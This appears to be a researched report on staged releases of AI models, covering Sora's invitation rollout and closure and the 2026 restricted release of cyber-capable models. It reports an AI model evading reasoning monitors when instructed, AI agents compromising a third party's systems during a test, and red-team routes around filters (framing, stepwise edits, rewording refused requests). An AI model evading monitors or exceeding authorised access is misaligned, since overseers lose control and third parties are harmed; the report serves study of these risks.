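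| 30 September 2025 | Invited users in the US and Canada | Real people appeared only by consent; copyrighted characters appeared unless the owner objected |
| 6 October 2025 | Developers, through an API | Other companies could build Sora 2 into their products |
| 29 October 2025 | Anyone in the US, Canada, Japan and South Korea | No invitation needed, "limited time only" |

### What the artists and red teamers found

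The 300 invited artists came from more than 60 countries. They made more than 500,000 requests over nine months, or about 1,700 each, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). OpenAI therefore saw far more use per person than it had with DALL·E 2's first 200 users, though a group of 300 can still miss a rare kind of misuse. Separately, red teamers in nine countries tested the product from September to December and checked more than 15,000 generations.

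The red teamers found that certain medical and fantasy settings weakened the filters against sexual content until OpenAI added more safeguards. They also worked towards forbidden videos in steps, using Sora's editing tools to alter the most worrying clip that the filters had allowed. A filter that checks each request separately can miss this, because each step may look acceptable by itself. Users could also turn a harmless picture of someone into a sexual or deceptive video. OpenAI used these findings to adjust its filters and lists of blocked words, and it moderated uploads of people more strictly.

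The artists told OpenAI that a visible watermark limited what they could do with their videos, so OpenAI let paying users download files without one. The files still carried hidden metadata recording where they came from. OpenAI also concluded that a storytelling tool should allow some sensitive subjects that ChatGPT would treat more cautiously.

Artists could judge how a watermark affected their work, but they were less able to judge how its absence would affect strangers who saw a clip online. OpenAI used some of the artists' requests to build its safety tests. It did not say what share of the 500,000 requests had broken its rules, although it had published such a rate for DALL·E 2.

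### The artists' leak

On 26 November 2024 a group of the testers put up a web page where anyone could make videos with Sora. The accompanying letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company valued at $150 billion. A few would have their films screened through a competition. The letter also said that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist could share it. The group did not oppose AI tools for art, but thought OpenAI was running the programme mainly for publicity.

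OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and testers had no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). The company required only that they use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

This is a better answer to the complaint about unpaid work than to the one about approval. DALL·E 2's users could show the public that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts. If Sora's testers needed permission to share each video, they could not easily have exposed a similar fault, and outsiders could have learned very little from a lack of public complaints.

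After about three hours, OpenAI shut off access for all the artists, including those who had not signed the letter. It could do so because the page only passed requests to OpenAI's own servers. Sora's weights never left the company, unlike those of Stable Diffusion in 2022.

OpenAI launched Sora publicly 13 days after the protest. Red teamers had been testing the product since September, so the company was probably already preparing to release it when the protest began.

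### The December launch

On 9 December OpenAI opened Sora to adults who paid for ChatGPT, except in most of Europe. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) said the company was releasing the technology now to give society time to develop norms and safeguards. It did not explain the European exclusion, but said OpenAI was working to expand access in the coming months.

Computing capacity soon limited the rollout further. ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* reported that OpenAI paused new accounts on launch day because of heavy traffic. OpenAI's *Sora video generation is disabled for new accounts* says the company also temporarily turned off video generation for new users because it lacked capacity.

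ABC News wrote that only a small set of invited testers could make videos of humans. OpenAI's documents describe a narrower limit that applied to uploading photographs or videos of real people. OpenAI planned to monitor the pilot group closely and extend the feature as its safeguards against deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) improved. The Sora 2 system card, published almost ten months later, gave no results from the pilot.

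Sora also rewrote users' prompts to remove the names of public figures, avoid the styles of living artists and describe branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI had customised one of its GPT models to look for other companies' content.

The system card included results for several of the filters, including one that had to reject realistic pictures of children while allowing cartoons and sketches. In a test on almost 5,000 images, it recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children, or 97.9%. It also wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults and 323 of 1,050 fictional children, so OpenAI had accepted many false alarms about drawings in order to miss few real children. OpenAI's table appears to swap the percentages for realistic and fictional adults, but the counts are clear.

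In tests for nudity and suggestive content, checks on users' requests stopped 97.25% of rule-breaking samples, and adding checks on the finished videos raised this to 97.59%. The video checks caught about one in eight of the samples that had passed the request checks. Because the test had only around 200 samples, that was roughly one video, which is too few to judge how well the video checks work.

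A third filter caught 98.2% of requests for deceptive election content, and 88.8% of its flags were correct. OpenAI tested the filter on artificial prompts, and real users might have phrased their requests in ways it handled less well.

### Invitations to Sora 2

Sora 2 could add speech and sound effects to its videos. OpenAI released it on 30 September 2025 in a free iPhone app with an endless feed of users' clips, much like TikTok. OpenAI said a staff trial a week earlier had gone well, and its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) mentioned that colleagues were making new friends through the app.

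OpenAI gave two reasons for admitting the public by invitation. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists invitations, along with limits on uploads, as part of the company's iterative deployment. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to make sure that "you come in with your friends". These aims conflict, because watching a small group closely requires limiting its growth, while a social network needs people to bring others. Users shared invitation codes publicly, and some reportedly sold them for $10 to $45 despite OpenAI's ban, according to Gulf News' *Why OpenAI’s Sora invite codes are in high demand*.

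Sora had strict rules on depicting living people. A user could record a short video to create a "cameo", a likeness that Sora could place in any scene, and decide who else could use it. The user could later withdraw permission or remove any video containing it. OpenAI said Sora would block all other real people, and Sora did not accept uploaded videos or photographs of realistic people. OpenAI admitted teenagers, whom it had excluded from the first Sora, with tighter filters and parental controls.

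OpenAI reversed the default for copyrighted characters. Before the launch, it had begun telling studios and talent agencies that their material could appear unless they opted out, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, warned that OpenAI was exposing itself to lawsuits (The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok*, 2025).

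OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards with thousands of prompts based on red teamers' attacks. Across six categories, the safeguards blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos, with the lowest rate for violence and gore and the highest for self-harm. They allowed 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless videos, a rate OpenAI had not reported for most of the first Sora's filters. The six categories did not include copyrighted characters, dead public figures or fabricated news, which soon caused much of the trouble.

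### The first three weeks

In the app's first week, a reporter found videos of a fascist SpongeBob SquarePants and of Ronald McDonald fleeing the police in a hamburger car, according to NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025). OpenAI told NPR that it knew about the copyrighted material and felt that allowing it gave users more freedom. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, replied that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the studios' (MPA, 2025).

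By then OpenAI had changed its policy. In *Sora update #1*, posted three days after the launch, chief executive Altman promised rights holders a system closer to opting in, with detailed control over how users could depict their characters, and said he planned to share revenue with them. The Decoder reported that users soon found the app blocking terms such as "South Park".

Altman told reporters the following Monday that people had reacted differently to the videos than they had to the idea of them. "It felt more different to images than people expected," he said, according to Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. The strength of the reaction may have surprised him, but the copyright dispute came from a rule that OpenAI had deliberately loosened. The first Sora had avoided copying brands, and Altman wrote in his post that the company had discussed the issue at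 length before the launch.

Sora 2's restrictions also failed to cover dead public figures. OpenAI had written in the system card that the model would not generate public figures from text, and had mentioned no exception for the dead. Yet users readily made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and others. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* described some that showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store or making racist remarks. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop, as did Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams.

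OpenAI blocked videos of King on 16 October after his estate complained. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should have the final say (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025)). It let other estates request the same block, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review. Living people had to opt in to being depicted, but the families of dead people had to notice the problem and opt out, and a historical figure with no estate had nobody to make the request.

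The opt-in rule covered living actors, but OpenAI's filters did not always enforce it. Bryan Cranston found that users could generate his voice and likeness without his consent, and he told the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards (SAG-AFTRA (2025)). The statement's description of the fault did not include its cause or the number of other actors affected.

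Altman had expected people who agreed to appear in Sora videos to make their cameos either public or private, but many wanted to share them with conditions. Within a week OpenAI let users write instructions for their cameos, such as keeping them out of political videos. A laboratory test could hardly have revealed this preference, because people had to see what others did with their faces before they knew what they objected to.

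Fabricated news was easy to make with Sora. On 14 October, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims that had recently spread. When Sora refused, the analysts reworded the request up to twice. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora* that the app produced videos for 16 of the claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, and one showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots.

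The test left out claims about named officials because Sora's rules already blocked those. It shows how little effort a person needed to make a misleading video, but not how many users tried. On 10 October, Sora produced a lookalike of Ukraine's president from a description that avoided his name. The same request failed on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI seems to have blocked that workaround.

Sora 2 put a moving watermark on downloaded videos, but a free online tool removed it in about four minutes. NewsGuard found three clips that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying protesters. They drew millions of views even with the watermark visible, and many viewers appeared to believe them. OpenAI said it was working on a clearer mark.

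### Why the invitations did not prevent these problems

The invitation phase was too large and grew too fast for OpenAI to fix faults before many people encountered them. "We thought we could slow down the ramp; that didn't happen," Altman said. A million people downloaded the app in five days, although some were still waiting for an invitation code. By contrast, DALL·E 2 had been out for more than three months before OpenAI began inviting its first million users. On 6 October, while still rewriting the copyright rules, OpenAI also opened a preview of Sora 2 to developers.

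Invitations limited who could make videos, but anyone could see them once a user had posted them on another social network. Many of the people with the most reason to complain were not users. Bernice King, for example, could come across a fake video of her father without a Sora account. OpenAI had asked DALL·E 2's first users not to share realistic faces, but it designed the Sora app for sharing. It could have slowed the spread of bad videos by disabling downloads for the first few weeks, although users could still have recorded their screens.

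The staff trial was smaller, and OpenAI's employees were unlikely to be representative of the public. They had little reason to make videos that would embarrass their colleagues or employer, and they had only a week.

A longer trial might not have changed the copyright policy. OpenAI could have learned that studios would object to a fascist SpongeBob by asking them and waiting for their answers, without involving users, and it could have consulted the estates of famous people the same way. A small phase can show that a filter fails to enforce a rule, as Sora's did with Cranston, but the developer has to decide beforehand whether the rule is acceptable to the people it affects.

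Altman defended the release by arguing that people ignore OpenAI's technology until they can use it. He also expected rivals to soon offer equally good video without OpenAI's safeguards, and wanted society to get used to realistic fakes first. This is a reasonable case for showing people the technology early, but a weaker defence of the opt-out rule, because OpenAI could have shown how realistic the videos were without using other companies' characters.

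The phase did lead OpenAI to act quickly. It announced a new copyright policy within three days and blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in a little over two weeks. A slower response would probably have been harder to defend while journalists and film studios were publishing examples almost daily.

### The end of invitations

On 29 October OpenAI dropped the invitation requirement in the US, Canada, Japan and South Korea. In its post, reproduced in BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025), OpenAI described the change as temporary and gave no reason for it. The Android app came out a week later, and Android Authority could start using it without an invitation code.

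This expansion came nine days after the joint statement on Cranston. OpenAI had by then tightened its rules on characters, historical figures and actors, but in the post it did not present these changes as evidence that the app was ready for more people, or cite any test of the new safeguards. When it expanded access to DALL·E 2 and GPT-3, OpenAI had at least said that better safeguards gave it the confidence to do so.

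### The closure

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. It closed the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for the API, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

An OpenAI spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power as a reason for the closure and said that the Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the world, now to advance robotics (Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Altman told employees that the closure would free resources for the next generation of models, according to a report in The Information cited by MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026).

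Forbes had estimated that Sora's videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day, and an executive had called the cost "completely unsustainable" (Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app*, 2026). That rate would come to about $5.5 billion a year, though OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reported that Sora had used a great deal of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it was falling behind competing models. OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools and business customers, where it was competing with Anthropic.

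During the invitation phase, OpenAI already knew about the cost problem that would help to end Sora. In his post three days after the launch, Altman wrote that people were making far more videos each than OpenAI had expected, and that it would "have to somehow make money for video generation". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the launch's main lesson so far was that the company needed more computing power.

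AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentioned the earlier alarm over deepfakes, but OpenAI did not mention safety in its public explanations for the closure. OpenAI's actions also suggest that safety was not the main reason. It let developers generate longer and sharper videos from 12 March and added an editor to the app on 19 March, five days before it announced the closure (TechInformed). It then planned to keep the API open for almost five months after the app closed.

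Copyright had also become less of an obstacle with at least one studio, Disney, which had agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The companies ended that partnership along with the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Moderation and legal disputes may have added to Sora's costs, but OpenAI has not said by how much.

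Closing the app did not remove videos that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere. Civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for the harm Sora had caused, and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre published their criticism alongside an extract from Field's article.

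## Models released only to chosen partners for fear of hacking, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that build or maintain important software. The company feared that attackers would otherwise use the model to find flaws in that software and exploit them. In September, OpenAI and Google restricted GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon for similar reasons.

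These restricted phases had a new purpose. OpenAI had admitted 200 people to DALL·E 2 partly to learn how they would use it, whereas Anthropic wanted its partners to repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's first phase should therefore be judged largely by how many flaws the partners fixed in time.

| Model | First users of the restricted version | What the public could use |
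|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, from 7 April | Nothing at first; a later model with safeguards in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers, then approved security users | The model with cyber safeguards, from 3 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Approved cyber defenders, from 30 September | Nothing at first; wider access to follow stronger safeguards |

### Claude Mythos Preview

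Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Mythos Preview and its partner programme together. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. On launch day, Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's concern that the model could make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

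The launch partners were 11 companies and nonprofits, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

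### What the partners found and fixed

The first results came on 22 May, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

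Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000, because publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated.

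Repairs were much slower than discovery. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Coopersmith (2026), in a post to a security mailing list titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, wrote that Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws of all severities as disclosed and 97 as patched.

Some of the gap was due to timing, since maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that it was adding to the load on overworked maintainers, some of whom asked it to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws rated high or critical.

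Anthropic said that patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average. This figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so the eventual average is likely to be higher.

Companies fixing their own code patched vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already publicly available. Anthropic said the difference was largely because open-source projects rely on volunteers. Having staff to repair flaws may therefore have mattered more than having the strongest model to find them.

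### Unauthorised users

A few people outside the programme reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the programme's first day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), published on 21 April, they belonged to a private online forum and had used the model regularly since the announcement, though not for cybersecurity.

One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Hackers had obtained information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and the group used it to guess where to find the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

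If the report is correct, people whom Anthropic had not approved used the model for two weeks during its most restricted phase. The weak point was apparently one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so choosing trustworthy partners could not have prevented this. The group seems to have done no harm, but only because its members chose not to.

### What Anthropic required for a wider release

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release other models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. Glasswing's partners, like Voice Engine's, could probably tell the developer little about how well such safeguards would stop criminals.

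On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that each would have to meet its security requirements before getting access. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. Later that month it released Fable 5, a public version of its next Mythos model, with safeguards. It had not said beforehand how robust the safeguards needed to be.

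By December, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of those for Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply to use several Anthropic models with fewer blocks, at three levels of access. One of them, Opus 5.5, is not in the Mythos line, but with its safeguards off it scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's cyber tests, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Restricting the Mythos models would therefore do little good if the safeguards on Anthropic's other models were weak.

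### GPT-6 Astra: a public model with restricted abilities

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but reserved its most advanced cyber capabilities for approved users. In August it had warned that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

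On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. During this test, the model also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led trials, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

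An outside evaluation was a little less alarming. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This differs from OpenAI's account, and the difference matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets. The accounts may differ because they used different standards for "hardened".

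OpenAI said better safeguards prompted the public release. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 requests still got past the model's training, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters, monitoring and stricter rules for accounts it considered risky.

OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened these protections. It paused some of the model's training for two weeks after agents running other OpenAI models compromised a third party's systems during a cyber test. The delay suggests that safety affected the schedule, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

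OpenAI made Astra generally available on 3 September, two days after declining to give reporters a date. That day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become less dependable, because Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI first gave the fuller cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It acknowledged that its restrictions would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI said it would adjust the safeguards to reduce interruptions and expand access through Daybreak, but did not say what results would trigger either change.

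In November, OpenAI kept this split for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The public version had tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a version with fewer refusals was meant only for approved security users, whom OpenAI would keep monitoring.

### The UK government's test of Astra

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that both versions of Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, in which testers had deliberately left a way in. The new network, Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

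GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

Several conditions limit what the result says about attacks on real companies:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.
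- The network had automated security software, but no security team watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and lacked recent security updates.
- The models had a single, narrow goal.

Lack of internet access may also have limited the models' results, and AISI thought that more money, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved them. It described the findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

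AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra gives some idea of what an approved user could do with fewer safeguards, or what a thief could do with that user's account. It did not measure what an ordinary customer could do. The results also support OpenAI's decision to rate the model as Critical. AISI ran the test before launch, so OpenAI could have used the findings when it tightened the public safeguards.

### Gemini 4 Argon

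On 30 September Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It gave the model first to members of its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes this as early access for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. The aggregator ThreatCluster reported that the programme had started four weeks earlier with more than 650 partners, which would make it much larger than Glasswing.

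These defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails. Google planned to admit paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers next, according to Mirko Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).

Google published less striking evidence of danger than Anthropic or OpenAI. It said Argon had found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, which earlier leading models had missed. It did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Argon tied for first place on a test of repairing security flaws, with a score of 68%. The results for finding flaws came from internal tests.

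Google said that before a broad release it was strengthening safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It said it was also adjusting the guardrails based on early testers' feedback and taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. But defenders using a version without cyber guardrails cannot tell Google how often those guardrails block legitimate work unless they also try the guarded version.

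Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that, as of the start of October, Google had not confirmed a date for general launch. It is unclear whether the public had access to Argon by December.

### Is a head start for defenders worth it?

Attackers and defenders who use similar models will often find the same flaws. A software maker needs to fix a flaw only once to protect everyone who installs the update. If software makers get a model several months before attackers get a comparable one, the attackers should find fewer flaws left to exploit.

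Giving defenders early access works only if their lead over attackers is longer than the time needed for repairs. If defenders have a six-month lead, and most users install a patch within three months of the flaw's discovery, most flaws found in the first three months will be fixed in time, but later ones will not. With a three-month lead, almost every flaw defenders find will still be open when attackers catch up.

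In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched the first version, Mythos Preview, on one test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported in May that each had completed AISI's simulated company attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10, though ten attempts are too few to show a clear difference between the models. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

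Defenders may have a longer lead over criminals than Anthropic had over OpenAI, because a rival's model helps attackers only if they can get it to do what they want, and good safeguards make that harder. The lead could end immediately if a developer released such a model without safeguards or someone stole one. Astra had been public for almost four weeks when Google restricted Argon, so the extra protection from withholding Argon depended partly on how well Astra's safeguards worked.

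Slow patching is a more serious objection because it held back Glasswing from the start. Fortune (2026) argued that AI could find and exploit flaws so quickly that it might leave defenders more exposed. A long list of unpatched flaws is also dangerous, since anyone who stole it would not need a model to find them.

Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as it donated to open-source security groups, but maintainers' time turned out to be scarcer. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. By then many partners were also using the model to write patches. A head start is therefore most useful to an organisation like Mozilla, which can fix its own widely used software, and less useful to a volunteer project with a backlog of reports.

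Access was also very unequal. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted only about 200 organisations by early June. Organisations without access still benefited when partners patched software that both used. But a hospital with a custom system got no such help with it, and a small security firm had to compete with launch partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had the model first.

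The restrictions may also have helped the developers commercially. Landymore, writing in Futurism after the reported break-in, mocked Anthropic for having "hyped" Mythos as too dangerous for the public. Such claims bring publicity, which gives a company a reason to exaggerate the danger. Free credits also introduced the model to some of the world's largest companies, which might later pay for it. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and AISI's tests confirmed that the model's abilities were unusual.

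## June 2026: the US government decides who gets access

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, but its account of the model's hacking abilities alarmed officials in Washington. In June, the US government began to influence who could use new models. It barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down in response. The government then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 Sol first to a small group of approved customers.

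| Date (2026) | What happened | Form of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump set up a voluntary review of advanced models | Published executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Company decision |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models | Private letter citing export law |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned for a list of organisations | Second private letter |
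| 26 June | OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners | Government request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew its controls; Fable 5 returned the next day | Letter and a post on X |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public | Company decision after government tests |

### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

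The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to it and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get it next. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

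Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though press reports usually described it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long a partner-only release can then last or set a condition for ending it. Because the tests are classified, outsiders might not learn the threshold that makes a model covered.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. The section therefore creates no new power to license models, but it leaves agencies' powers under other laws in place. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

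### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to bypass the safeguards that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

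Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

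Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, was later asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Kessler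 said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for assessing models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### How strong was the evidence?

Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It first described the results as a few known, minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

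Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic listed, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and similarly found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, O'Brien reported. Stamos said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

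Stamos's support matters because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. But a bypass demonstrated on easy flaws might work on harder ones, where Fable's underlying abilities exceeded those of its rivals. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such abilities. The government could have responded with results from a test on harder targets, even without describing the technique, but it published no such evidence.

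CAISI's reported view makes the decision harder to explain. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the body Kessler credited with assessing models thought well of the safeguards Fable had when Lutnick acted. CAISI may still have considered the remaining risk too high, or Lutnick may have relied on intelligence from elsewhere.

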